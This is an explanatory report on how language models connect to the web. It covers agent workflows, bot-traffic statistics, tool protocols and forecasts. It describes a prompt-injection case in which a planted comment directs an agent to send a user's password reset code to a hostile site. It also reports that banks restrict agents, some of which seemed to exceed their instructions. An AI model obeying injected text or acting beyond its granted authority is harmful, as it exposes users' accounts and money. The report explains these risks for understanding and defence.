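# Will a large part of the internet be connected to language models, and what would that change?

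## What it means to connect the internet to a language model

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that responds to its input with text, including code and commands. It has no contact with the internet on its own, so somebody has to build the software that brings it web pages or sends its output to a calendar, shop or bank. A connection is any ongoing arrangement that lets a language model read from, write to or act on an online service.

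Connections range from a search company copying a newspaper's site every night to an app with access to someone's email account. People who disagree about how much of the internet AI will reach often have different kinds of connection in mind.

The web's designers built it for human readers. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) traces that assumption through page layout, which is made for the eye, advertising, which pays for human attention, and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles sites use to block programs. The paper argues for rebuilding the web for machines. But language models can already more or less read pages written for people, so companies could start connecting them to the web before it was rebuilt.

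### Four kinds of connection

The oldest kind of connection is copying. A bot is any automated program that sends requests to websites, whether or not a language model is involved. A crawler is a bot that copies pages in bulk, for a search index or for training a model. For example, a crawler might copy a food blog's recipe for lentil soup along with millions of other pages. A year later, a model trained on those pages might give a similar recipe to someone who has never heard of the blog.

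A live fetch is a page request that an AI assistant makes while answering a user's question. For example, if a user asks whether the corner pharmacy opens on Sundays, the assistant requests the pharmacy's page, finds the opening hours and answers.

A site can also run a model inside its own service. A familiar example is a shop's support chat, where a customer can ask about a late parcel. The site owner picks the model, pays for it and decides which records it can look up.

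An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it takes several steps towards a goal without a person dictating each one. A chatbot helps draft an email, while an agent could in theory take in a colleague's message, work out a reply and send it (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). A browser agent operates ordinary web pages by reading the screen or the page code and then clicking and typing.

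Cloudflare, whose servers stand between many websites and their visitors, lets site owners control three kinds of AI traffic separately. *New options to manage AI traffic* labels them Search, Training and Agent. Search and Training both involve crawlers, but the scheme separates them because a search index should send readers back to the site, while a training run takes the content without sending any. Agent covers both live fetches and browser agents, since both act in real time for a person. That grouping is reasonable if you can see only incoming requests, but the difference matters to the user because a browser agent can buy something on a page, while a live fetch only reads it. The scheme leaves out the shop's support chat because a model on the site's own side doesn't arrive as outside traffic.

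These kinds of connection also overlap. NLWeb, a Microsoft proposal that Bandara and colleagues discuss, would give a website its own language interface, which would also let other people's agents access the site.

### One request, step by step

Suppose someone asks an agent to "move my dentist appointment to an afternoon next week." The functions the agent would need exist. MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Work Agent and New GPT-5.6 Models* (2026) describes a link between ChatGPT and Apple's iCloud that lets ChatGPT read, schedule and update calendar events, and search, read and send mail.

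1. Software around the model assembles a long text. It begins with the company's standing instructions and a list of tools (search the calendar, change an event, open a web page, send an email), each with a description and the details it needs. Stored notes about the user may follow, and then comes the user's sentence.
2. The model reads all this and produces a tool call, a short piece of text in a fixed format that amounts to "search the calendar for 'dentist'". Nothing has happened to the calendar yet. The surrounding software recognises the format, attaches the user's login token and sends the request.
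3. The calendar service returns an entry: check-up, Tuesday 8 December, 10:00, with the practice's web address. The software adds this to the end of the text, and the model works from the whole thing, company instructions included.
4. A second tool call asks for free afternoons in the following week. The calendar service returns Wednesday and Thursday.
5. The calendar entry is only the user's own note, and the actual booking sits in the dentist's system. If the practice offers a "reschedule" tool, the model can call it. If there is only a booking page, the agent opens that page in a browser, and the page's text or a picture of the screen joins everything the model has read so far. The model produces a click command, the software clicks, and the site shows a free slot on Thursday 17 December at 15:00.
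6. The software may now stop and ask the user. Meta (2026) describes its agent, Muse, as checking with the person before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. Whether moving a dental check-up counts as sensitive is a design choice.
7. The user agrees, the software clicks, and the practice's site changes the booking and displays a confirmation. The model reads the confirmation, calls the calendar tool to move the entry, and writes a sentence to the user.

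The "reschedule" tool in step 5 depends on a tool protocol, a shared format for listing the actions a service offers and how models can call them. The best-known example is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which ChatGPT supports for custom connections, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry. With a shared format, a dentist's software supplier can write one link instead of one per model, which makes integration cheaper. Without one, the agent has to click through the website.

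The company wrote some of what the model read, the user wrote one sentence, and strangers wrote the rest, including the practice's web designer, an advertiser, and perhaps a patient who left a review. The model received all of it as one stream of text, or of text and pictures. Developers mark where each part came from and train models to give the user's words priority, but the model has to apply that priority by interpreting the same stream, because no separate channel carries only commands.

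OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* warns users about prompt injection, which is text written to make a model treat it as an instruction and placed in material the model will read. In the page's example, an agent doing research reads a malicious comment that directs it to fetch a password reset code from the user's Gmail and send it to a hostile website. OpenAI advises users to enable only the apps that the current task needs, which implies that the damage depends on what else the user has connected.

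### From the Semantic Web to background agents

*The Semantic Web* (Berners-Lee, Hendler and Lassila, 2001), a much older proposal, used medical appointments as its main example. It opens with Lucy, whose mother needs physical therapy. Lucy's agent gets the prescription from the doctor's agent, looks for well-rated providers within 20 miles that the insurance covers, and matches their free slots against her diary and her brother's. Her brother dislikes the plan because the hospital is across town, so he has his own agent search again with stricter preferences. The article's glossary defines an agent as software that pursues a user's goals "without direct human control or constant supervision", which would also fit the products of 2026.

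The method was quite different, though. Site owners would label their pages for machines in three-part statements (subject, verb, object), and shared vocabularies called ontologies would define each term, so that a program could tell a billing address from a street address. The clinic's office manager would add the labels with off-the-shelf software. Dalhousie University's *Software Agents* reproduces a diagram from the article that shows Lucy's agent relying on links to ontologies at every step. According to one caption, machines would comprehend labelled documents and data, "not human speech and writings".

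With language models, a clinic no longer has to label the information on its website for machines, because the model can read the text written for people. This saves the clinic work but gives the user less precise information, since a sentence can have several meanings, unlike a labelled statement. The text can also contain instructions that the model might follow.

In March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT, which let the chatbot call outside services such as travel and restaurant booking sites. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published MCP in November 2024. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which filled in forms and placed orders in a browser running on OpenAI's servers. Its successor, ChatGPT agent, came out in July 2025. VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer* describes it as able to use connected apps directly or to work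 through a browser with the user's login.

AI browsers such as OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet followed. Their agents work inside the browser, where the user is already logged in to accounts. Thejmakers were worried enough about this access to limit it. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas* states that the agent cannot download files or install extensions, and that it pauses on certain sensitive sites to make sure the user is watching. Anthropic instead offered a browser extension, which it opened to all paying subscribers in December 2025, according to its *Release notes* (2026).

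In autumn 2026 the personal agent became a mass-market product. A personal agent works for one user and has access to that user's accounts, mail or money. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September, OpenAI announced its Dots on 29 September, and Anthropic opened a research preview of Claude Duet on 21 October. Google also has one, Gemini Spark. These agents run on computers in the cloud, so they keep working when the user's phone is off. The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent* explains that Duet can check a user's accounts every few hours and contact them only when something needs attention. A person using Atlas was likely to be in front of the screen, but Duet can start working because of something it read, even while the user is asleep.

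Huckins (2026), in *La web agéntica ya está aquí*, announced in November that the "agentic web" had arrived. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Web*, define it more strictly. They require agents that persistently plan and carry out tasks, services that agents can access, and continuous interaction between agents. When Muse fills in a booking form designed for people, it meets the first condition and perhaps part of the second.

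### Reading, writing, and acting with money or credentials

The technique behind a connection says little about how much harm or good it can do. A better guide is what the connection permits.

At the lowest level of connection, a language model can only read. In November 2026 Anthropic began a test that lets American subscribers link their bank, credit card, loan and investment accounts to Claude. The information is sensitive, but the release notes describe only viewing balances and asking questions, not moving money.

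The next step is writing, such as sending messages, changing files or altering a calendar that other people rely on. According to the same release notes, Claude's connection to Microsoft 365, the office software, could only search and read until 7 July 2026, when it gained tools to send and organise email, manage calendar events and update files. Anthropic left these tools off until an administrator consented to the new permissions and enabled them, and it kept Teams, Microsoft's chat service, read-only.

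At the highest level of connection, an agent can act with money or credentials. A payment may be hard to reverse, and a login lets the agent do anything the account holder could. Access at this level is the strongest form of delegated authority, which is the permission a person or firm gives an agent to act in its name, subject to any limits they set.

The companies' own controls follow much the same order. Meta lets users allow Muse to read their mail but not send any, and Muse pays with a one-time card number. OpenAI's Dots look for useful work through read-only connections, and users set rules for what a Dot may do alone, what needs approval and what is forbidden, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI's Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026). Anthropic's Duet asks before it sends, pays, signs or deletes. It cannot trade securities or transfer money between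 accounts even if the user approves, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App*. These are the companies' descriptions of their products, which are weaker evidence than tests.

Meta and Anthropic both also say that the agent uses passwords without seeing them. This makes it harder for the agent to leak a password, but it doesn't limit what the agent can do once it has logged in, which is what worries banks. Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo have begun restricting agents that customers had given their logins to, according to HotNews.ro's *Noua promisiune a industriei AI riscă să aducă și mai mult haos*. Some agents seemed to go beyond their instructions, and a bank cannot easily tell whether the customer asked for an action or the agent misunderstood.

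The ranking applies to single connections, but permissions combine. Mailboxes receive password reset codes, so an agent that can read mail and type into web pages is close to holding the credentials of every account tied to that mailbox, even though the user granted only read access to the mail.

### Five denominators

"A large part of the internet" is ambiguous unless we specify the denominator. At least five are in use, and they can give very different answers from the same facts.

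Page requests are the easiest to count. The request share is the fraction of them that comes from bots, or from a particular kind of bot. O'Reilly's *This Week in AI* cites Cloudflare data that put "agentic bots" at 57.4% of web requests, though the figure appears to cover all bots, including those that don't use a language model. The request share also gives more weight to users who open more pages. If 100 people each plan a trip, and ninety of them open 6 pages each while the other ten use agents that open 54 pages each, both groups make 540 requests. Agents then account for half the requests but only a tenth of the trips.

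The number of websites connected to language models depends on what counts as connected. Most public sites probably qualified years ago if a visit from a crawler is enough, but the number must be far smaller if a site has to offer its own tools through a tool protocol. A count of websites also gives an abandoned blog the same weight as Amazon.

Judging by OpenAI's figures, far more people use a chatbot than hand it work. The company reported about 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users and about 35 million weekly users of its professional work tools, roughly 3% as many, according to Reuters figures relayed in Arutz Sheva's *OpenAI משנה כיוון* (2026). Even those 35 million have not necessarily given an agent access to an account.

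The measure closest to what most people mean by the question is the share of tasks completed each month, such as moving appointments, buying tickets and disputing bills, that agents carried out. This share is also hard to measure from outside, because a booking looks much the same to the dentist whether a person or an agent made it, and an abandoned attempt still generates traffic.

The measure that matters most for security is the permissions that users and firms have granted, including which accounts an agent can access and what it can do in each. Company announcements give only the number of apps available to connect, over 4,000 for Dots and over 6,000 for Duet, not how many of those connections people have switched on. Someone who gives an agent access to a mailbox, a calendar and a payment card adds one to the count of people and three to the count of permissions. If the agent then works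 through tool calls and never loads a web page, it may add nothing to the count of page requests.

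## How much of the internet is connected now

Page requests are by far the best measured of the five denominators, and most claims that AI has taken over the internet come from a single chart of them. The numbers for people, websites and text are less complete, and there is no good public count of the tasks agents complete or the permissions they hold. Several of the companies that do the counting sell tools for identifying or controlling bots, so they gain when website owners worry about bots, though that doesn't make their counts wrong.

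### Page requests

On 3 June 2026 Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, posted on X that bot traffic had passed human traffic for the first time. He was citing Radar, Cloudflare's public traffic tracker, which showed 57.4% bots and 42.6% people, as Wheatley reported in *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026). Other readings that month put the bot share at 57.5%, in Tom's Hardware's *Bots have now passed human traffic online, Cloudflare boss laments*, and 57.2%, in Hello Partner's *Bots have now surpassed human traffic online, says Cloudflare CEO* (2026).

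The tracker's front page, Cloudflare's *Worldwide Overview*, labels the measure "Share of HTTP requests for HTML pages". An HTTP request is a browser or program's message asking a server for something, and HTML is the page's code. The chart therefore leaves out images, video and most of what phone apps load. Someone who watches a two-hour film on a website adds a request or two to the human side, while an evening spent in a banking app may add none.

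The chart also leaves out most sites, because they don't use Cloudflare, and those sites could have more bots or fewer. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, put the company's share at just over 20% of the web. Botcrawl, a small security blog, objects that Prince's claim treats Cloudflare's partial view as more authoritative than it is.

TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) uses the same Radar data and attributes 35.49% of all HTTP requests from July to September 2026 to bots. This is lower than their share of page requests, as you would expect, because a person's browser also loads a page's pictures, fonts and scripts, while many bots load only the text. Together, the two June figures imply that people generate about two and a half times as many requests per page as bots do.

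The table shows both counts. The HTML figure for 2025 comes from Ukrinform's *Боти вперше перевершили людей за обсягом трафіку в інтернеті*, and the August figure comes from The Next Web's *Dead internet theory becomes measurable fact as AI agents flood the web*.

| Bots' share on Cloudflare's network | Late 2025 | June 2026 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for HTML pages | about 53% (end of year) | about 57.5% | nearly 58% (August) |
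| All HTTP requests | 29.35% (September) | 34.79% | 36.15% (September, provisional) |

People often confuse bots' share of all requests with their share of requests for pages. FlowingData's *Bot traffic surpasses human traffic* (2026) compares the June figure of 57% with a share of 30% nine months earlier and raises the question of whether it will reach 90% the next year. The 30% almost certainly refers to all requests and the 57% to pages. Measured the same way at both dates, bots' share rose by between five and seven percentage points, not 27. Cloudflare's September post *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) adds to the confusion by describing more than half of "the traffic" reaching its customers' sites as automated, which is true for pages but not for all requests.

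The date when bots overtook people is just as uncertain. The Next Web puts it in June, when Prince announced it. Prince gave no exact day. He called the data "a bit messy" and told NBC News that the shift had started in the previous six months, according to *Bot web traffic has overtaken human web traffic, data shows*. Ukrinform reports that bots were already ahead at the end of 2025. VPN Central's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare's Web Page Traffic Data* cites Cloudflare's annual review, which found that non-AI bots were sending more page requests than people at the start of 2025.

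The claim that bots have overtaken humans "for the first time in the Internet's history" looks hard to defend. Imperva, another security company, had already put bots at 51% of web traffic for 2024, as Ukrinform notes, so bots probably took the lead well over a year before the announcement. The lead has possibly changed hands more than once, since the bot share fluctuates. TechSpot's *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet* (2026) recorded a share of about 56% that had reached 62% within the same week.

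Some of the change in the measured bot share comes from how Cloudflare classifies visitors. It has to guess from behaviour whether a visitor is a person, and *Bots outnumber humans online*, by Ma and Wong, quotes its former head of AI research, Avani Wildani, calling this "a constant struggle" across the industry. In September 2026 the daily bot share of all requests rose from about 33% to about 40%, as much as it had grown in the whole preceding year. TechnologyChecker suspects that Cloudflare changed its classification, because new bots are unlikely to have arrived that fast. But the monthly share had been climbing since January, so the upward trend is probably real even if its size is uncertain.

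### How many bots have a language model behind them

AI bots sent an average of 4.2% of page requests on Cloudflare's network in 2025, according to VPN Central. If bots of every kind sent about 53% of page requests by December, very roughly half of all page requests came from bots with no AI label, such as search indexers, uptime monitors and programs trying stolen passwords. TollBit, which sells publishers tools for charging AI companies, counted visits and got a roughly similar result. It found one AI visit for every 31 human visits at the end of 2025, up from one for every 200 at the start of the year.

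The AI share has grown since. TechnologyChecker added up Cloudflare's categories for AI crawlers, AI search and AI assistants, and found that they made up 32.49% of bot traffic in the third quarter of 2026. Bots made 35.49% of all requests, so the AI share of all requests would be about 12%, or roughly one in nine. This estimate assumes that the bots Cloudflare can identify resemble those it can't, which may well be false.

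Google's main crawler gathers pages for ordinary search and for AI products in the same visit. Weiss and colleagues complain that site owners therefore can't tell which purpose a request served. Search-engine crawlers, including Google's, made up another 26.14% of bot traffic that quarter. If you count them as AI crawlers because some of what they copy ends up in AI answers, AI accounts for more than half of bot traffic.

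Most AI traffic comes from crawlers copying pages. Weiss and colleagues report that training accounted for 52% of crawler requests in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025, while mixed-purpose crawlers accounted for over 36%. Cloudflare has since reclassified some search crawling as training across its whole history, so the exact rise depends partly on labels. In TechnologyChecker's figures, live fetches made up only 2.66% of AI crawling in July 2026, up from 1.38% a year earlier.

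Prince attributed the crossing to "agentic traffic", which Wheatley takes to mean systems that search the web when someone asks a chatbot a question. Weiss and colleagues go further and describe the whole non-human half as agent traffic. Cloudflare's own categories don't fit either account, since live fetches are growing quickly but are still a small share. Agents that don't identify themselves could account for more, but then Cloudflare has no way of knowing that they caused the crossing.

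HUMAN Security (2026), which sells bot management, analysed more than one quadrillion interactions during 2025 on a different set of sites, its customers' platforms. It also found that training crawlers produced most of the AI traffic, at 67.5%. The rest included agents and "scrapers", HUMAN's word for bots that collect fresh pages for AI search and news summaries.

Scraper traffic rose 597% over the year, and traffic from agents and agentic browsers rose 7,851%. The second figure is widely cited, but HUMAN's announcement doesn't give these products' share of total traffic. Growth from 1 request in 100,000 to about 80 in 100,000 would produce the same percentage. HWSW's *Lerohanták a botok az internetet* points out that these products were not widely available in 2024, so the increase is not surprising.

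Growth rates for AI traffic as a whole are lower but more useful. The AI traffic that HUMAN measured nearly tripled between January and December 2025. Requests from AI bots on the network of Fastly, a company that delivers web content, rose about 30% between January and May 2026, roughly 6.5 times as fast as human traffic, according to *AI bots are reshaping the internet as human traffic loses dominance* (Shrivastava, 2026).

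### Agents and the tasks they finish

*The Great Divergence* (Weiss, 2026) puts AI agents that browse, fill in forms and carry out tasks at 0.16% of verified bot traffic in the first quarter of 2026. The figure deserves some caution because the document looks like a Cloudflare Radar report but isn't on the company's official site. It also covers only bots that identify themselves, so it can miss agents working in a person's own browser, whose traffic looks much like that person's.

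In October Cloudflare announced that daily requests from AI agents had grown by more than 1,700% in a year, or about eighteenfold. Agents made up 0.16% of verified bot traffic in the first quarter, so even if all that growth had come afterward and no other bot traffic had grown, their share would still be under 3%.

Figures for October 2026 from the security firm HUMAN suggest that the autumn's personal agents sped up the growth of agent traffic. Agent requests on its customers' sites were about 8 times August's level, as Search Engine Journal reports in *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees*. Meta's newly launched Muse sent 59% of them, and Meta and OpenAI together sent nearly 90%. Requests from agents other than Muse still more than tripled in those two months, so Muse's launch doesn't explain all of the growth.

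Those agents mostly viewed product and search pages, which received 85% of their requests. Checkout and payment pages received 1.9%, down from 2.4% in September, but the number of requests reaching them still roughly doubled in a month because total requests grew so much. HUMAN classifies requests only by the page they reach, so these figures don't show how many orders agents placed. One order can take several checkout requests, and an agent that fills a basket and then stops to ask its user may never place an order. HWSW reports that the checkout and payment share was also close to 2% in HUMAN's 2025 data, so agents are sending many more requests, but the share going to those pages has not yet grown.

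DataDome, which also sells bot identification, saw much slower growth. AI agent traffic on its network rose 41.5% in the third quarter of 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*). The total was nearly 25 billion requests (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI agent traffic surges as security systems struggle to detect impostors*). Muse existed for only the last three weeks of that quarter, which explains part of the gap. The two companies also have different customers and may define "agent" differently (HUMAN excludes crawlers).

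Both firms can overcount or undercount agents. Meta tells users that Muse's browsing will appear to websites as their own activity, and about half of Muse's requests on DataDome's network carried no cryptographic signature on 10 November, according to Search Engine Journal. A site without good detection would count those visits as human. Malicious bots also pose as well-known AI tools, which inflates the count of agents.

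There is no reliable public count of the purchases agents have completed, the appointments they have moved or the bills they have disputed. Payment companies are probably best placed to count purchases, because a card network can see whether a payment went through. Visa and Mastercard both introduced schemes in October 2025 that help merchants recognise agents, according to Observer's *Matthew Prince Wants Cloudflare to Gatekeep the Agentic Web* (2026).

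### Websites and text

There is no good count of websites that run a language model inside their own service, or of sites that offer tools through a protocol such as MCP. Someone surveying a million sites from outside can't easily tell whether a support chat uses a language model or a fixed menu of replies. Counting the tool servers listed in directories wouldn't be reliable either, because a listing doesn't prove that the service works or that any agent calls it.

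Crawling is easier to measure, but its reach depends on whether you count sites or pages. Weiss reports that Google's crawler had fetched roughly 8% of the distinct web addresses in a sample from Cloudflare's network, about 1.7 times as many pages as Anthropic's crawler and 1.76 times as many as OpenAI's. That would put the two AI companies below 5% each. A crawler could visit every site in the sample and still miss most of the addresses, because one shop can generate a huge number of them from its search box and filters.

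In July 2026 crawlers got a normal response to 47.66% of their requests, down from 73.50% a year earlier. More than a third of requests ended in the type of error servers return for missing or forbidden pages. TechnologyChecker attributes the drop to sites blocking and rate-limiting crawlers. Refused requests return no page content, so the number of requests can rise while the internet becomes less connected to language models.

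Another measure is how much of the web's text models have written, rather than how much they have read. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) analyzed almost half a million English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering the years since 2021. It used Open Pangram, a detection model that looks for word choices and sentence patterns more typical of AI than of people. In a random sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was over a third.

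The gap between 10% and a third exists because most of the web is old, and a page from 2014 counts the same as one published today. The share also varies by type of site. In January 2026 the detector flagged 9.35% of .com pages, 4.59% of .org pages and around 1% of .edu and .gov pages.

Pew Research Center acknowledges that the detector, Open Pangram, makes mistakes in both directions on individual documents, but it doesn't give an error rate for the headline figure. Pew's older samples allow a rough check. Open Pangram flagged 1.09% of .com pages from January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT, and nearly all of those must be false alarms. If the rate has stayed the same, about one of the ten percentage points is error. That rate could have risen if people have picked up chatbots' writing habits. The study has no similar check for AI text that the detector missed, such as a draft that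 a person carefully rewrote.

However, a website isn't connected to a language model, in this report's sense, just because AI wrote its text. If a hotel owner asks a chatbot to describe the breakfast room and pastes the answer into the hotel's website, the site has no ongoing link to the model. Pew measured how much of the web's new text passed through a language model, and that can include all the text on an unconnected site.

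### People, firms and permissions

Chatbot use is already common. Weiss and colleagues estimate that 2.5 billion people, over 30% of humanity, regularly use generative AI. Their report draws partly on a Cloudflare presentation to investors. In the United States, around half of adults use chatbots and 24% use them daily, according to Pew Research Center. Hello Partner reported that ChatGPT's app reached one billion monthly users in June 2026.

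Using a chatbot usually involves at least an occasional live fetch from the web, so by the loosest definition a large part of the world's internet users are connected. Stricter definitions include far fewer people. OpenAI's work tools have only a small fraction of ChatGPT's users, and in November Observer still described consumer adoption of agents as in its infancy.

Surveys of firms have a related weakness. They tend to ask whether a business uses AI, as the US Census Bureau's does. A bakery that drafts its menu with a chatbot counts the same as a bank that lets agents update its customer records, although only the bank has authorized software to change anything. A more useful survey would ask which systems an agent can write to and whether a person approves each change.

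No one has published data on what permissions users give language model agents. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic must know how many users have linked a mailbox and how many let the agent send email from it, because their software checks those settings before each action.

### How 0.1% of tasks could make half the requests

Prince likes to illustrate the rise of bots with shopping. He says a person looking for a product might visit 5 websites, while an agent doing the same job might visit 5,000. These numbers are not measurements.

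Suppose people have 100,000 shopping tasks and hand 100 of them to agents. They do the other 99,900 themselves at 5 visits each, making 499,500 visits. The agents do their 100 tasks at 5,000 visits each, making 500,000 visits. Agents then account for about half the traffic, even though people still do 99.9% of the shopping tasks themselves.

More generally, if people delegate a fraction *f* of their tasks and each delegated task takes *k* times as many requests as a person would make, the agents' share of requests from people and agents combined is *kf* / (*kf* + 1 − *f*). The share of tasks that would give agents half the requests depends almost entirely on *k*:

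| Requests per delegated task, relative to a person's | Tasks delegated when agents send half the requests |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | about 9% |
| 100 | about 1% |
| 1,000 | about 0.1% |

Nobody knows the right value of *k*, the number of requests an agent makes for each one a person would make, and it must vary enormously by task. An agent moving a dental appointment opens about as many pages as its user would, while one asked to find the cheapest washing machine in the country might open thousands. If agents made 1,000 requests for each human one, people would have to delegate only half their tasks for agent traffic to reach a thousand times human traffic, as Prince forecasts.

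The same formula can be used in reverse to estimate what share of tasks people had delegated to agents in early 2026. If declared agents made up 0.16% of all bot traffic, as they did of verified bot traffic, they sent about one request for every 1,400 from people. With *k* at 1,000, people had delegated about one task in 1.4 million, and with *k* at 10, about one in 14,000. The data predate Muse and miss agents that pass for human visitors, so the true share was probably higher then and is surely higher now. But the estimate varies a hundredfold with the choice of *k* alone, so it is a poor basis for saying how much online activity has moved to agents.

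Request share is a good measure of how automated traffic affects site owners' finances. They pay for the servers that answer each request, and they earn little from advertising when the visitor is a program. The effect is the same whether a million requests served a million people or one agent.

Changes in request share don't reliably show whether people are delegating more to agents. The share can rise while delegation stays flat if developers let agents check more pages before answering, and it can fall while delegation grows if shops offer tools that return in one call what used to take fifty page loads. Growth in logged-in sessions and completed payments from identified agents would be a better sign of delegation, especially if the companies reported how many different users those agents acted for.

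## The case that nearly everything will be connected soon

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told developers in May 2025 that his company was building "the open agentic web", according to Mint's *Microsoft envisions a web driven by AI agents*. He meant a web where both people and agents look things up and get things done. Republic World's *Satya Nadella Sounds AI Alarm* reports that in November he predicted that Microsoft's business of selling tools to people would become "an infrastructure business in support of agents doing work".

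At the New York Times DealBook Summit in November 2026, Nadella discussed sites that depend on human visitors. He expects agents to disrupt the large intermediaries, as search engines like Google once disrupted portals like Yahoo, according to 24matins' *Internet va changer de visage et Satya Nadella sait pourquoi* (2026). That earlier shift changed who paid whom for traffic. UA.News' *Microsoft chief Nadella says AI agents could change internet economics* reports that he thinks companies that sell advertising by the number of people who see it will have to charge by the click or the transaction instead.

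In March 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, complained on X that people still wrote most content for other people, although nearly all of the attention would soon come from language models. For example, he wanted software documentation to be a single text file for a model to read, rather than a set of pages for a person to click through.

Yang and colleagues attribute the agentic web to assistants getting better at long tasks and users getting more comfortable handing over whole jobs. In their account, people remain the "end users", but agents become the "mid users" that navigate the web for them. If someone asks for a flight to New York next weekend within a budget, the agent compares the options and books one without asking further questions.

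Chang, Lin and colleagues go further in *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper* (2025) and expect agents to replace traditional software completely. A personal assistant would replace most apps and deal with each company's agent without a platform in between. They are designing a protocol for such a network, so they have a stake in the prediction, as Nadella does.

In *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, Seth Herd (2023) expected the internet to be full of language-model agents within a year. He had no product to sell and found the prospect frightening. He was reacting to Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, early programs that ran GPT-4 in a loop, splitting a goal into subtasks and checking progress. BabyAGI took about three days to make, and GPT-4 wrote all the code. Herd argued that if agents are that easy to build, anyone can run one and nobody can stop them all. He later wrote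 that progress had been slower than he expected.

These arguments rest on four mechanisms. Shared protocols make connections cheaper to build, browser agents can use sites that have added no support for them, capable models are getting cheaper to run, and shops that refuse agents risk losing customers to shops that accept them. All four are real, but they don't all support the same kind of connection, and they make a much stronger case for models reading nearly everything online than for models acting on nearly every site.

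### Fewer connectors to build

Suppose 10 assistants need to work with 1,000 services. If developers connect each pair separately, they need 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 connectors. With a shared protocol, each assistant and each service adds support once, so developers write only 10 + 1,000 = 1,010 pieces of software. For *N* assistants and *M* services, the number of pieces drops from *N* × *M* to *N* + *M*.

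Newcomers gain the most. An eleventh assistant gets access to all 1,000 services by adding one piece of software instead of 1,000. An established service gains less, especially if it planned to support only the two biggest assistants.

The dentist's "reschedule" tool from the earlier example shows what a service has to do to offer an action through MCP:

1. The practice's software supplier writes an MCP server, a program that sits between the booking system and outside assistants. In it the supplier defines a tool, with a name such as "reschedule_appointment", a short description and the inputs it needs, here a booking number and a new time.
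2. The patient adds this server to their assistant and logs in to the practice. The part of the assistant that communicates with servers is the MCP client.
3. The client requests the server's list of tools and adds it to the text the model reads.
4. When the model produces a call to the tool, the client sends the call to the server in JSON-RPC, a standard format in which one program asks another to run a named function.
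5. The server checks that this patient may change this booking and that the slot is free. It makes the change and returns the result, which the client adds to the model's text.

WebMCP puts the same idea inside an ordinary web page, so the practice needs no separate server. A script on its booking page calls a function named registerTool, which gives the browser the tool's name, description, inputs and the code to run. An agent with the page open can then call the tool directly instead of looking for the right button. Salkever (2026) points out in *The Web Is Growing a Second Interface* that the site can reuse its existing login and booking logic.

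A related project, MCP Apps, lets a service send a small interactive display back to the assistant. This suits choices that people make better by eye, such as picking a seat on a plane. Salkever is editor-in-chief of the Agentic AI Foundation, which promotes these standards, but even he expects sites to keep an interface for people alongside a separate one for agents.

The arithmetic assumes that everyone will settle on one protocol, and so far they haven't. *A Baseline Assessment for the Agentic Web Technology Stack* (de Santana and Cortiz, 2026) describes MCP and five other protocols, though some of these do different jobs. AP2, for example, handles payments and records what the user asked for, so that someone can compare it with what the agent put in the basket.

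Suppose there were five protocols that were true rivals. If every service had to support all five and each assistant supported one, 1,000 services and 10 assistants would need 5,010 pieces of software, about half the original 10,000. If the assistants supported all five and each service picked one, they would need only 1,050. Rivalry between protocols therefore adds little work as long as the few large assistant companies support all of them, and they have the engineers to do so.

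Chang and colleagues suggest another way round the problem. Two agents could describe their needs to each other in plain language, agree on a format, write the code for it, test it and save it for next time. They concede that this is slow and depends on how well the models write code. But if models can write connectors with little effort, needing even 10,000 of them may not be much of an obstacle.

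A harder problem is that a shared format doesn't give tools a shared meaning. De Santana and Cortiz cite evaluations of MCP servers that found 755 name clashes over the word "search" alone. An agent connected to a bookshop, an airline and a mailbox might see three tools called "search" and have only their descriptions to tell them apart. The ontologies of the Semantic Web were meant to resolve this kind of ambiguity. Language models handle loose descriptions much better than older software did, but they can still pick the wrong tool.

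Of the four mechanisms, protocols do the most to make agents' actions reliable, because the server can check a request before anything changes. But they only help where a site's owner wants agents to act, and making a connector cheaper to build doesn't give an owner a reason to build one.

Owners can do even less work if models only need to read their sites. Adyen, a payments company, found that AI bots sent 11.6% of more than 10 million requests to its documentation site, according to Salkever. Most of the generative-AI traffic came from assistants helping programmers as they wrote code. Adyen responded by publishing plain-text versions of its pages and a downloadable copy of all its documentation, much as Karpathy had recommended.

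Documentation is probably the easiest content to connect to language models. Adyen earns money when programmers connect their shops to its payment system, so unlike a newspaper that depends on advertising, it doesn't care whether a person or a model reads the instructions. Yet even at Adyen, AI bots made less than 12% of requests.

### Pages made for people

An agent can book an appointment with a dentist who has never heard of MCP, as long as the practice has a booking page the agent can use. This is the best reason to expect connection to spread quickly, because it doesn't require millions of site owners to build anything.

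Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, believes it has already happened. He told Huckins that people thought they had to build a bridge for agents, but the agents "just were able to cross the bridge already". The English wording comes from an extract in *The Agentic Web Is Here* (Corky, 2026), a post on the discussion site Drudge Retort.

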